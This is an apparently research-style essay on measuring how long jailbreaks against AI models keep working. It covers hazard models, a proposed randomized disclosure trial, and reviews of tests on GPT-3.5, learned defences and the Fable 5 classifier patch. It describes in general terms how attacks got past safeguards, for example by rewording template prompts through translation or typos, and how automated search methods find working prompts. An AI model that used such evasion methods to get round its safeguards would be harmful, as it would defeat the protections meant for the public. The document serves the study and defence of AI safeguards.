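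When a jailbreak stops working, it is often unclear whether disclosure or a model update was the cause. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested jailbreaks on several leading models in May 2026, disclosed the results, and later repeated the tests on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Four older attacks failed on every question in one benchmark, and the paper's own attack had become much weaker. Either the disclosure or the change of model could explain this. A tester can sometimes tell which by continuing to test the old version while the provider still offers it. If the attack still works on the old version but fails on the new one, the change of model stopped it.

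### Attacks that die and revive

The simplest multi-state model has two states, working and failing. If a working attack dies at rate d and a failing one revives at rate r, the share working at time t is

r / (d + r) + d / (d + r) × exp(−(d + r)t).

With d at 0.10 per week and r at 0.02, 20% of the attacks work after 26 weeks, compared with 7% if none can revive. The share never falls below 17%, because revivals eventually balance deaths. The tester estimates d by dividing the number of deaths by the total weeks that attacks spent working, and r by dividing the number of revivals by the total weeks they spent failing. The weekly model can be extended in the same way, with one regression for the working weeks and another for the failing weeks.

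Both regressions should include model updates, because an update can make attacks work again as well as stop them. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, sent the same 7,826 harmful requests to three Anthropic models. Single-attempt persuasion attacks succeeded on 3.00% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% to Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% to its successor, Fable 5.1. The success rate of attacks that search through many versions of a prompt changed proportionally less, from 8.5% to 5.0% and then 8.8%. But on requests concerning child safety, the search attacks' success rate fell by almost half between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

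A single estimate of an update's effect would hide these opposite movements, so the statistical model needs separate effects for each family and subject. Part of the rise on Fable 5.1 may also come from a change in the attacker, because Franco used a newer AI model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1 and did not rerun them on Fable 5. The prompts were freshly written, so the rates also don't show whether any particular string started working again.

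## Designs that tell a general defence from a patched string

A provider that quickly blocks every reported string can look better than one that stops the whole technique. Suppose people report one string from each of 12 families, and each string has four siblings that nobody reports. Provider A blocks exact wordings, at a hazard of 0.30 per week, while the siblings die at a background hazard of 0.03. Provider B takes twice as long to respond, but its fixes cover the whole family, so all the strings die at a hazard of 0.15. After eight weeks:

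| | Reported strings dead (of 12) | Siblings dead (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 11 | 10 |
| Provider B | 8 | 34 |

Anyone who tracks only the reported strings will rank A first, even though attackers still have 39 working strings against A and only 18 against B.

### Choosing at random what to report

A study therefore needs some attacks that the provider has not received, and it must choose at random which attacks to report, because the ones people normally report differ from the rest in severity and popularity. No published study of a hosted model appears to have done this, so the design below is a proposal and its numbers are invented.

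Laboratory researchers already control which attacks a defence has seen. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) gave defences a few examples of each of six attack strategies, then tested them on new attacks of the same kind, unseen variants of each strategy, and harmless requests from real users. For a strategy that encodes the request, the unseen variant used a different code. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) trains a detector on all but one family of attacks and tests it on the family left out.

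The same idea works on a live service if the tester controls the reports:

1. Collect 24 families of five strings each, and confirm that all 120 strings work.
2. Sort the families into 12 pairs with similar severity, popularity and starting success rates. Toss a coin to decide which family in each pair to report.
3. Draw one string at random from each chosen family and report all 12 on the same day, through the same channel. Each report contains the string but no explanation of the technique.
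4. Probe all 120 strings every week for eight weeks, along with harmless control prompts.

This produces 12 reported strings, 48 unreported siblings and a comparison group of 60 strings from unreported families. The pairing follows the advice in *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (Maass, Pridöhl and colleagues, 2021) to balance the groups on relevant variables before warning anyone about a flaw. The coin toss has to choose between families because choosing between strings would put a reported string in nearly every family, leaving almost no comparison group. The draw within each family stops the tester from choosing the strongest string to report, which might stop working at a different rate from its siblings even without a report.

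Good siblings are hard to write. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) pairs each known jailbreak with 19 harmful variants: ten paraphrases, two translations and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling. Before any patch, the four models in its main test already refused between 18% and 40% of the originals and variants combined. A tester who skipped the check in step 1 would wrongly count these refusals as deaths.

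The siblings should also differ from the ones the provider is likely to write. Peng and colleagues tested defences that learn from up to 1,000 variants of each strategy, which a language model writes from the reported examples. If the tester generates siblings with a similar model and similar instructions, the provider may train on near copies of them. Having people write at least some of the siblings is safer.

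### Predicted results

At a constant hazard of h per week, the share of strings that stop working within eight weeks is 1 − exp(−8h). The table gives the number of strings expected to stop working if the family-level defence blocks siblings at a hazard of 0.25 per week, and if a defence across families also blocks the comparison strings at that rate. The last column shows how often the model refuses legitimate requests near the forbidden subjects.

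| The provider's response | Reported strings (12) | Siblings (48) | Unreported families (60) | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10 | 13 | 2% |
| String-level patch | 11 | 10 | 13 | 2% |
| Defence at family level | 11 | 42 | 13 | 2% |
| Defence across families | 11 | 42 | 52 | 2% |
| Refusing whole subjects | 11 | 42 | 52 | 30% |

The reported strings stop working at the same rate under all four active responses, so that rate can't distinguish between the responses. The siblings, which are other strings from the same family, show whether a defence blocks the whole family or only the reported string. The comparison group shows whether it also blocks other techniques.

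The last two rows have the same deaths and differ only in the harmless controls, which show that the provider in the last row achieved those deaths through over-refusal. Canesse and colleagues found a similar contrast in a small Gemma model. Two patching methods each made it refuse about 87% of the harmful prompts, but it still answered 87% of similar harmless prompts with one method and only 28% with the other. The researchers therefore report the two scores separately, which is sensible here too, since a combined score would hide how much usefulness the provider gave up.

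The type of harmless control also matters. Few real users will notice if a model refuses a question about baking bread inside a role-play jailbreak, but many will notice if it refuses ordinary debugging. Maple and colleagues found that three large models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to the same requests in plain wording, and suggest that the models may have been refusing the style of a jailbreak regardless of its content. A tester should count refusals of harmless questions inside jailbreaks separately from refusals of legitimate work.

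Sending 12 reports at once may also change how the provider responds. Twelve examples of different techniques may be enough to retrain a classifier, while a single report might lead only to a blocklist entry. The results apply to batched reports, so a tester who wants to know about single reports would have to send them one at a time.

### The ratio of excess hazards

The deaths can be condensed into one number, the ratio of excess hazards:

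R = (sibling hazard − comparison hazard) / (reported hazard − comparison hazard).

The denominator is how much reporting a string raises its hazard, and R is the fraction of that increase that carries over to its siblings. For the string-level patch, R = (0.03 − 0.03) / (0.30 − 0.03) = 0. For the family-level defence, R = (0.25 − 0.03) / (0.30 − 0.03) = 0.81.

The tester estimates each hazard by dividing deaths by attack-weeks, as before. Using the shares of dead strings instead would give 0.94 for the family-level defence, and this figure would rise towards 1 in a longer study because nearly all the strings in the reported families would eventually die. R is meaningless if the provider ignores the reports, because the denominator is then close to zero.

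If strings stop working independently of one another, the 95% interval around 0 is about −0.1 to 0.1, and the interval around 0.81 is about 0.4 to 1.7. The study could therefore tell the two defences apart, but it could not show whether the family-level defence protects against siblings as well as it does against the reported string or only half as well. Nearly four fifths of the uncertainty around 0.81 comes from having only 12 reported strings.

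### Protection that fades with distance

Siblings range from near copies to prompts that share only a technique, and R averages over all of them. Vaccine researchers face a similar problem, because a vaccine based on one strain of a virus may protect poorly against others. They use sieve analysis. *SieveSifter* explains that the vaccine's immune response acts as a sieve, blocking some viruses and letting others through. *Vaccine sieve analysis on deep sequencing data using competing risks Cox regression* (2025) traces the method to papers by Gilbert and colleagues from 1998 and 2001.

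In a sieve analysis, researchers sequence the viruses that infected people in a vaccine trial, measure how much each differs from the vaccine strain, and compare infection rates between the vaccine and placebo groups at each level of difference. *Quantifying how single dose Ad26.COV2.S vaccine efficacy depends on Spike sequence features*, a study of a COVID-19 vaccine, defines efficacy against a variant as one minus the hazard ratio for that variant. According to *Malaria Genomics, Vaccine Development, and Microbiome*, the malaria vaccine RTS,S had an efficacy of 50.3% over a year against parasites that matched it in the relevant region and 33.4% against those that did not. Efficacy against mismatched parasites was thus about two thirds of efficacy against matched ones, a ratio much like R.

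An average can also hide opposite effects. In the HIV vaccine trial HVTN 505, the vaccine showed no overall benefit, with a hazard ratio of 1.25 (95% interval 0.71 to 2.21). *Sieve analysis of breakthrough HIV-1 sequences in HVTN 505* (deCamp, Rolland and colleagues, 2017) estimated hazard ratios of about 0.20 for the viruses closest to the vaccine strain, 1.0 at intermediate distances and over 2.0 for the most distant, but it had viruses from only 47 people. In another HIV trial, RV144, *Comprehensive Sieve Analysis of Breakthrough HIV-1 Sequences* found no clear evidence that efficacy fell with distance in the regions that antibodies target, so studies should test for such a gradient rather than assume it.

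deCamp and colleagues also could not tell whether the vaccine had blocked the closest viruses or had made viruses change faster after infection, before anyone sequenced them. Jailbreaks raise the same ambiguity. If a tester collects whatever attacks are circulating after a patch, they may differ from the reported wording because the patch stopped the similar ones or because attackers reworded them. Siblings written before the report avoid this, because their wording never changes.

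Jailbreak testers can also use simpler mathematics than vaccine researchers, because they know every string's distance before testing begins and can add it to an ordinary hazard model. In a vaccine trial, researchers learn a virus's distance only when someone becomes infected, so they use special methods such as the one in *Proportional hazards models with continuous marks* (2009). A more recent HIV study, *Quantifying how HIV-1 envelope sequence features impact vaccine efficacy*, still uses a model of this kind for distances.

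For example, let d be the share of words that differ from the reported string, and suppose the excess hazard halves with every additional distance D:

h(d) = 0.03 + 0.27 × 2^(−d/D).

The ratio of excess hazards at distance d is then 2^(−d/D). If each family's four siblings are at different distances, the expected shares of dead strings after eight weeks are:

| Words changed | Narrow patch (D = 5%) | Broad patch (D = 50%) |
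|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| 10% | 54% | 88% |
| 25% | 26% | 83% |
| 50% | 21% | 73% |
| 100% | 21% | 54% |

Twelve siblings are too few to give a reliable result at any one distance. If six of the 12 die, the true share could be anywhere from 21% to 79%. The tester should fit one curve to all the siblings and report D with its margin of error.

The share of changed words is a crude measure, since inserting "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning. It can still track real differences in success rate, because the best prompt that Shen and colleagues tested worked more often as they changed more of its words. Testing a filter based on meaning would call for a measure of meaning, so the protocol could specify one distance based on words and another based on meaning.

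Rewording can weaken an attack even without a patch. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that compares prompts with known jailbreaks. When the researchers swapped in synonyms to make 1,440 jailbreaks look less familiar, the share that succeeded fell from 4.9% to 1.4%. Distant siblings may therefore start closer to the threshold for death and cross it sooner. To correct for this, the tester can pick one string at random from each unreported family, treat it as the reported one, and measure distances from it. Reporting can't have caused any gradient in these families, so they serve as the placebo group.

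### When the comparison group is protected too

The ratio of excess hazards, R, fails when a defence works across families, because the comparison hazard then rises to 0.25 as well. This gives R = (0.25 − 0.25) / (0.30 − 0.25) = 0, the worst score and the same one a string-level patch gets.

The tester can solve this by measuring the background hazard before sending any reports. If the tester starts with about 153 strings and probes them for eight weeks, about 33 will die and 120 will remain for the trial. Replacing the comparison hazard with this earlier hazard of 0.03 gives a ratio of 0.81 for the siblings. The same calculation also gives 0.81 for the unreported families, so the tester can detect the general defence. The tester must count the 33 early deaths, because looking back only at the strings that survived until the report would give a background hazard of zero, a version of the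 immortal time problem.

Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2024), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain*, warned a random two thirds of the companies involved in a type of advertising fraud. They then subtracted the before-to-after change among similar unwarned companies from the change among the warned ones. This difference-in-differences removes trends that affect both groups. For jailbreaks it would also remove the effect of a general defence, because that affects both groups too, so the tester has to report the comparison group's change as well.

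A rise in the comparison hazard may still have an unrelated cause, such as a planned model release in the week after the reports. A defence can stop many jailbreaks without being trained on examples of them. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) trained a defence only on plainly worded harmful requests, and it rejected 96% of attacks on average, about the same as a version also trained on two kinds of jailbreak.

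Staggering reports across providers in a random order can help show whether the reports cause unreported families to stop working. The tester sends the reports to one provider in January, another in March and a third in May. If unreported families start to fail at each provider soon after it receives its reports, the reports are a likely cause. With three providers, there are only six possible orders, so a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six. With four, the chance falls to one in 24. The method also assumes that providers don't pass reports to one another, and Maass and colleagues warn that recipients in different groups can learn of each other.

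Staggering the reports within a single provider is less useful for this purpose, because if the first batch leads to a general defence, few working strings will be left to test the effect of the second.

### Leaks into the withheld group

Other people may report the attacks that the tester is withholding. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes how users spread new jailbreaks by sharing them on social platforms. Suppose strangers report three of the 12 withheld families in the first week, and the provider has a family-level defence. The expected deaths in the comparison group rise from 13 to about 23, which could be mistaken for a weak defence across families. Looking at each family separately would help, because the three reported families would lose nearly all their strings while the other nine lost theirs at the same rate as before, whereas a defence across families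 should raise the hazard in most of them.

The tester's own probes can also reveal the attacks to the provider. Piet and colleagues built a detector that retrains every week on incoming prompts, using its own earlier verdicts as labels, so a provider with such a system could learn from attacks that nobody reported. Probing every group equally keeps the comparison fair, but the probes may still make strings in every group die sooner, which would make the provider's defence look more general than it is. To check for this, the tester can hold back some extra strings in each family and test them only at the beginning and end of the study. If far fewer of these have died than of the strings probed weekly, the probes probably caused some of the deaths.

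Families can also overlap. A jailbreak may combine role-play with an encoded request, and a patch for reported role-play attacks could stop it even though it belongs to an unreported family. Maple and colleagues assign each attack to its dominant mechanism. The same rule works here if the tester also records secondary techniques and repeats the analysis without the strings that combine techniques.

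### Too few families

The coin toss applies to families, so the number of families limits what the study can show. Suppose a patch partly covers each family and raises the sibling hazard to 0.10, so that 26 of the 48 siblings and 13 of the 60 comparison strings are expected to die. If strings die independently, a gap this large would almost never arise by chance. But if the strings in a family tend to die together, the same rates mean that about seven of 12 families die in one group and three of 12 in the other, and a gap that large arises by chance about one time in five.

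Writing 20 strings for each family instead of five would barely help in that case. More families would help, but they may be hard to find. Maple and colleagues' taxonomy has 17 mechanisms for single-prompt text attacks. To reach 24, a tester would have to add attacks that unfold over several exchanges or split some mechanisms, and splitting makes overlap more likely. It may be better to run the same trial at several providers, with a separate coin toss for each pair at each provider, so that a family reported to one provider is often withheld from another.

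### A fresh search before and after

A fixed set of siblings does not represent an attacker who sees the patch and looks for a way around it. Peng and colleagues note that attackers who know how a defence adapts may be able to design new strategies against it. Fixed siblings also go out of date. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

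The design therefore needs another arm, a search for new working strings in every family. The search runs once before the reports and again after week eight, with the same attacking model, instructions and judge, and is limited to 200 tries per family. A family in which the search finds no working string is right-censored at 200 tries.

If each try has a 1% chance of success before the reports, the search should break about ten of the 12 reported families. A string-level patch would leave that number unchanged. A general defence that cut the chance to 0.1% would reduce it to about two. A result in between would be the most informative. If nearly all the old siblings have stopped working but the search still breaks eight families, the chance per try has only halved, to about 0.5%, so the patch has blocked the existing wordings without making new ones much harder to find.

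The search has to include the unreported families to show whether they have also become harder to attack. Searching may alert the provider, which is a reason to give every family the same number of tries. Human attackers could replace the attacking model, but they learn from the first round, so a second team of similar skill should do the later search. With either kind of attacker, the result applies only to the level of skill and effort used.

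A study should count a jailbreak as successful only when the whole service returns a complete harmful answer. In the *GuardrailAgent* test, 16.1% of the reworded prompts got past the filter that compares prompts with known jailbreaks, but later layers and the model itself stopped most of them. Counting every prompt that evaded that one filter as a success would have overstated the success rate more than tenfold.

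### Is it right to withhold a report?

The design requires testers to withhold reports of working attacks for eight weeks, or 16 if the same strings were in the earlier period. Vekaria and colleagues defended a delay of this kind in their own study. They warned the control companies only at the end, because an earlier warning could have spread through business partners and spoiled the comparison. They argued that the harm from waiting was small and temporary, that the results could protect far more companies later, and that medical trials accept delays with higher stakes. They also arranged the study so that advertisers, the group most at risk, waited the least.

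The argument is weaker for jailbreaks because the people at risk may have no part in the study. Withholding a report also does more harm when the provider would have responded well. Over eight weeks, withholding the report on one family of five strings adds about four attack-weeks if the provider would have patched only the reported string, and about 19 if it would have stopped the whole family.

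Severity should set the main limit. Peng and colleagues note that responding after the fact is inadequate if a single answer can cause great harm, and more reasonable if an attacker needs a long series of exchanges. Maple and colleagues decided what to publish by considering the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one, whether that harm could be reversed, and whether a lack of information was what held attackers back. By that standard, a tester should immediately report anything that gives real help with biological or chemical weapons. This limits the findings to less severe jailbreaks, which a provider may fix with quick string-level patches while saving its general defences for severe ones.

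The protocol also needs a deadline after which the tester reports everything, including the siblings. Maass and colleagues likewise say researchers should inform the control group at the end. If a withheld attack appears in public or someone misuses it, the tester should report it at once. Its family should stay in the comparison group for the main analysis, because removing such families would exclude the attacks the provider was most likely to fix.

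The tester has an interest in finishing the study, so someone else should decide whether to stop it early. A trusted third party, such as a government testing institute, could hold a sealed, dated copy of all the attacks and have the power to release them. The copy would also prove that the tester wrote the siblings before the patch. Ideally the provider would agree to the trial in advance without learning the dates or techniques, although a provider that knows a trial is coming may handle reports more carefully than usual.

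### Trials run by providers

Providers could avoid most of the ethical problem by running the trial themselves. A provider that already has all 120 strings can build a defence from 12 of them on a private copy of its system, test it on the other 108 the same day, and then train on all 120 before release, so no user waits longer for a fix. The provider can also repeat the trial with hundreds of random splits to measure how much the result depends on the choice of families, and it knows exactly which version and safeguard produced each answer.

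Providers also have better data. Piet and colleagues say that real user traffic would be the most accurate test of a jailbreak detector, but privacy restrictions keep it from outside researchers. But a provider could publish only the split that makes its defence look best. An outside body could prevent this by drawing the splits, keeping some strings secret and agreeing with the provider beforehand to publish the result.

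An internal trial measures how far a defence generalises under good conditions, but it gives no jailbreak lifetimes. Only a trial with real reports can test whether an outsider's report reaches the people who build general defences or ends with someone adding a line to a blocklist.

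## What tests of real patches have found

Real patches have mostly stopped wordings already in circulation and have done much less against newly written prompts. In some tests, researchers sent the same attacks to a model before and after an update. In others, they trained defences on a few attacks and tried them on different ones. None of the researchers randomly selected which attacks to report to a provider, so each test provides only partial evidence of how well patches work.

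### A safeguard that recognised templates

The tests of GPT-3.5 by Shen and colleagues date from 2023 and concern models that are long out of date, but they are still a good example of how to find out what a patch reacts to. The researchers put 390 forbidden questions on 13 subjects to three dated versions of the model. They asked the questions alone, then inside 55 jailbreak prompts from the 11 largest groups, and also tried 129 prompts from smaller groups. The average success rates were:

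| | March | June | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| Prompts from the largest groups | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Prompts from smaller groups | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |

In June, adding a well-known jailbreak prompt raised the share of forbidden questions that GPT-3.5 answered from 41% to 67%. In November, it lowered the share from 42% to 10%. The rate for plain questions barely changed, so GPT-3.5 had not become more cautious about the subjects themselves. The November version also refused to add 1 and 1 when asked inside the failed prompts, so the best explanation is a safeguard that recognised the jailbreak templates.

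OpenAI probably did not rely on a list of famous prompts. Prompts from the smaller groups lost 74% of their success between June and November, compared with 85% for the largest groups. Most of the smaller groups had reached only about two websites or forums, so OpenAI is unlikely to have collected every prompt in those groups. It may have trained a classifier on features that many templates share, such as stock phrases. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the writers of the smaller groups' prompts may have copied phrases from the famous ones.

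Shen and colleagues then reworded the prompts by translating them into Chinese and back, having a language model rewrite them, or adding random typos. The average success rate on the November version rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. These changes keep the technique the same, so much of the protection must have depended on wording. The best prompt reached 86% with typos, about twice the rate for plain questions, so at least that prompt's technique still worked when the safeguard did not detect it.

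The result for the average prompt is harder to interpret, because even after rewording it did slightly worse than a plain question. The safeguard may still have detected many of the reworded prompts, or GPT-3.5 may also have become more resistant to the techniques. Rewording can also make a prompt less effective. The average success rate was 39% with typos in 5% of the words, but 28% with typos in 10%.

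These averages may also overstate how easy it was to get past the safeguard. On average, it took about seven to ten rewordings of a prompt to find one with a higher success rate than the original. Shen and colleagues don't say clearly whether their averages cover every rewording or only those that beat the original. If they cover only those, a random rewording would have worked less often than the averages imply.

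### When the name moved to a new version

OpenAI released the November version on 6 November 2023, but many developers did not get it. According to Chu and colleagues, the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" kept pointing to the June version until 16 February 2024, when it moved to one from January. Developers who used that name could presumably have kept using the old prompts for another 102 days, at close to their old success rates. A tester who followed the name rather than the dated versions would have recorded a death in February instead of November.

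The biweekly tests by Chu and colleagues covered the February change, when hand-written prompts largely stopped working but the success rates of three automated methods stayed fairly steady. Two of these methods, PAIR and TAP, use one AI model to write a prompt and another to score the target's answer. The first model then revises the prompt, up to 50 times per question in this study. The third method, GPTFuzz, makes random changes to hand-written templates.

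The update may have made the automated methods work harder even though their success rate held steady. Suppose a search needed five revisions before the update and 40 after it. Both are within the limit of 50, so both would count as successes, even though the second took eight times as many revisions. To detect this, a tester has to record how many revisions each success took.

Chu and colleagues also noticed small fluctuations after the February change and suspect that OpenAI kept adjusting the model. Chance could also explain them, because with 160 questions and one answer to each, a success rate can easily move by several percentage points. The data are good evidence of the large drop in February but weak evidence of smaller changes.

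Their tests of individual filters help explain which attacks survive. Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta, cut GPTFuzz's average success rate from 55% to 1%. It had a similar effect on nearly every other method that starts from a known template. The success rate of TAP, which starts from the question alone, fell only from 64% to 59%. With eight defences running together, TAP still succeeded on 19% of questions.

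GPTFuzz still worked after OpenAI's update but failed against Prompt-Guard, which suggests that the update covered a narrower range of wordings. However, Prompt-Guard's near-perfect results on templates may have depended on accepting more false alarms. When Piet and colleagues set it to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, it missed 13% of the jailbreaks in their collection.

### Defences that learn from examples

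Outsiders can't see how a provider turned a report into a patch, but researchers can build such patches themselves and test which attacks they stop. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of updating a defence after it had seen one successful example of each of six attack strategies. One method used a language model to write text patterns that match the examples, and another retrained a classifier on them. Both cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 15. On unseen variants, the text patterns lost much more of their effect than the classifier did.

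The retrained classifier reduced success by 99.6% on the familiar kinds of attack and by 93.6% on the variants. The variants therefore kept 6.4% of their original success, 16 times the 0.4% that the familiar attacks kept. This difference matters when an attacker can keep trying.

Most of the improvement came from training on extra attacks that a language model had written in the style of the examples. Without these, the retrained classifier let through an average of 12% of attacks across familiar kinds and variants. With 1,000 written for each strategy, it let through 1.3%. Two providers that receive the same report can therefore end up with very different defences if one trains only on the reported attack and the other also generates similar attacks to train on.

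The classifier hardly increased refusals of harmless requests, but Peng and colleagues trained and tested it on harmless requests from the same collection, which they acknowledge may partly explain the result. They also seem to have produced the test attacks in advance, so nobody was searching for a way around the updated defence. Because the defence had been given an example of all six strategies, the results show how well it generalised within each strategy, but not whether it would stop a new one.

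Piet and colleagues tested a detector on new families of jailbreaks. Their main dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. When set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, a detector trained only on the first month's data missed about 4% of the jailbreaks. Retraining it every week on its own classifications cut the misses to 0.3%, and having people label the new data did no better.

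This success depended on attacks changing slowly. The researchers made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by combining only 76 templates with different harmful requests. They sampled the templates according to popularity, so a typical week would have brought few new ones. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it.

The weekly retrained detector did much worse against two automated methods that were absent from the dataset. These methods attach machine-generated text to a harmful request, and about three quarters of the resulting prompts got a harmful answer. The detector caught 10% of the successful attacks from one method and 14% from the other. A defence can therefore keep up with gradual changes in familiar jailbreaks and still miss most attacks from a new family.

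A second system from Piet and colleagues did better because it tests what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. When the model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the jailbreak wrapper from the request and puts ten other harmful requests into the same wrapper. If the wrapper produces at least five kinds of harmful answer, the system labels it a jailbreak. It caught 51% of the successful attacks from one unfamiliar method and 79% from the other. However, it acts only after the model has given a harmful answer. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find new kinds of jailbreak, which analysts could then add to the detector's training data.

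### The Fable 5 patch

More recently, Anthropic patched a live service, Claude Fable 5. When it restored the model on 1 July 2026, it added a new classifier that it says blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

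If that figure is right, the technique no longer works on the new version by almost any definition. Anthropic adds that the model may still give some information in the remaining cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. But the company doesn't say how many tries it made. Establishing a block rate above 99% with 95% confidence would have taken about 300 tries, even if the classifier had blocked every one.

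The figure also doesn't show how well the classifier blocks siblings, because a string-level patch and a general defence could both score 99% on the reported technique. If Anthropic repeated the prompts from Amazon's report word for word, the 99% applies only to a few attack strings. If it varied the code and the phrasing, the figure also covers some siblings, but only ones Anthropic thought of.

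Two details suggest that the classifier blocks more than the reported wording. Anthropic says that it trained the classifier to block the behaviour described in the report, which is broader than a particular prompt. The company also admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which a filter for a few exact prompts wouldn't be expected to do. But the classifier could block a lot of harmless debugging and still miss a sibling that presents the same task differently.

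To settle the question, Anthropic would have to publish block rates for the old and new classifiers on three sets of prompts:

- siblings of the reported technique that were not used in training
- unrelated techniques for getting help with hacking
- ordinary debugging requests

The first set would measure how far the patch extends to siblings, as the ratio of excess hazards does in a study of lifetimes.

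The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, may already have much of this information. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". That assessment from government testers is meaningful support for the safeguards as a whole, but it is weak evidence that the patch helped, because the testers apparently praised the old safeguards in the same terms. If they sent the same attacks to both versions, their results could show how much the new classifier improved.

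### Can a safety margin stop unseen attacks?

Anthropic's main argument that Fable 5 resists unseen attacks relies on what it calls a safety margin, not on the patch. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and these requests make up the margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier should then unlock only something in the margin, such as routine defensive work, and not the dangerous abilities beyond it.

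For example, suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (clearly safe) to 100 (clearly dangerous), and a jailbreak lowers any request's score by 40 points. A request for a working cyberattack scores 80 without the jailbreak and 40 with it. A classifier that blocks everything above 60 would let it through, but one with a wider margin that blocks everything above 30 would still stop it, even if the provider had never seen the jailbreak. A request to find flaws in a piece of code would drop from 50 to 10 and get past both.

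The June bypass fits this account if Anthropic is right that it unlocked only ordinary defensive work. Anthropic says the same of all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June. Government officials took the bypass more seriously at first, but Anthropic found that weaker models could produce the same results, which supports its view.

The argument is weaker for jailbreaks that disguise a request completely. If a jailbreak makes requests look 75 points safer, the cyberattack in the example scores 5 and passes both classifiers. A wider margin helps only if most jailbreaks make requests look just a little safer, and nobody can know in advance how far the next one will shift the score. Anthropic accepts this limit. It expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually and also relies on other layers, including monitoring. It keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to study and stop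 jailbreaks.

The best support for the argument is that skilled testers spent a long time looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before release. None had found a universal jailbreak by 12 June. In survival analysis, this is a right-censored time to first success, and it is much longer than the ten minutes or seven hours that the UK institute needed for other systems. But the measures differ, because the total for Fable 5 combines the work of many teams using different methods.

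The margin may also change. When Anthropic restored the model, it said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce false alarms. It has since revised the biology safeguards, partly to widen access for researchers. If a provider narrows the margin, blocked jailbreaks could start working again even though nobody has removed a patch. Testers should therefore keep testing them after updates meant to reduce refusals.

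### Later tests of Fable 5

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports an outside test of Fable 5 against attacks that Anthropic may not have seen. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. Fixed techniques of the kind that worked in 2023, such as role-play templates and encoded requests, had almost stopped working, succeeding on 80 of 46,956 tries against Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 of 46,956 against Fable 5.

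Methods that write new prompts did much better overall, but not on the subject of the June patch. The table combines one method that searches for a working prompt with one that makes a single attempt at persuasion:

| Success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity requests | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| All requests | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

The cybersecurity results are the strongest outside evidence here that Fable 5's safeguards do more than block particular strings. The attacking model wrote new prompts, yet only four of more than 1,400 attempts succeeded. The protection also largely carried over to Fable 5.1, even though that model did worse overall. But it was specific to cybersecurity. On child safety, for example, the search method succeeded against Fable 5 on about one request in ten.

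These results are consistent with the safety-margin argument. The cybersecurity requests in this test were for plainly harmful things such as malware, which the classifiers should block most reliably. The June technique used requests that were close to ordinary debugging. Fable 5 could therefore block nearly all plainly harmful requests and still let through borderline ones like those in Amazon's report.

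Franco also found that Fable 5 answered only 56% of the attack prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts that got an answer, the search method succeeded about 10% of the time against both models. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against search comes largely from declining to answer. That protection is still real, since classifiers are meant to block requests. The more serious problem is that the benchmark contains only harmful requests, so it can't show how many legitimate users would also have been refused.

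The study also can't show what the new classifier changed, because Franco does not say whether the tests of Fable 5 took place before or after 1 July. A direct check would be to rerun the 11 attacks in 0DIN's catalogue that worked on the model's first day. If Anthropic did not train the new classifier on them, a large drop in their success would be evidence that the patch stopped more than the technique in Amazon's report.

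## From single lifetimes to how often some attack works

How often at least one attack works depends on how long each attack lasts and how often new ones appear. A provider can stop every jailbreak within weeks and still have a model that is vulnerable most of the time, because attackers may find a new jailbreak before the previous one stops working.

### Combining arrivals and lifetimes

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, covers this case. Suppose new working attacks appear at random, at an average rate of r per week, and last L weeks on average. In the long run, the mean number of attacks working at once is rL, and the chance that none works is

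exp(−rL).

To see why, consider an attack that appeared s weeks ago, which still works with probability S(s), the survival function. Adding this up over all past weeks gives the expected number of working attacks, which is r times the area under the survival curve, or r times the mean lifetime L. If the attacks also appear and stop working independently, the number working follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of random events, and the probability that none work is exp(−rL).

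| New attack every | Mean lifetime | Mean number working | Some attack works | Average gap with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 2 | 86% of the time | 4 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 1 | 63% | 4 weeks |
| 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 0.5 | 39% | 8 weeks |

Halving the lifetime makes gaps more common but no longer, because a gap ends only when somebody finds a new attack.

The formula needs the mean lifetime, but survival studies usually report the median. Suppose nine attacks in ten last one week and the tenth lasts 71 weeks. The median is one week and the mean is eight. With a new attack every four weeks, some attack still works 86% of the time. The few longest-lasting attacks therefore matter most here, and they are also the most likely to be right-censored.

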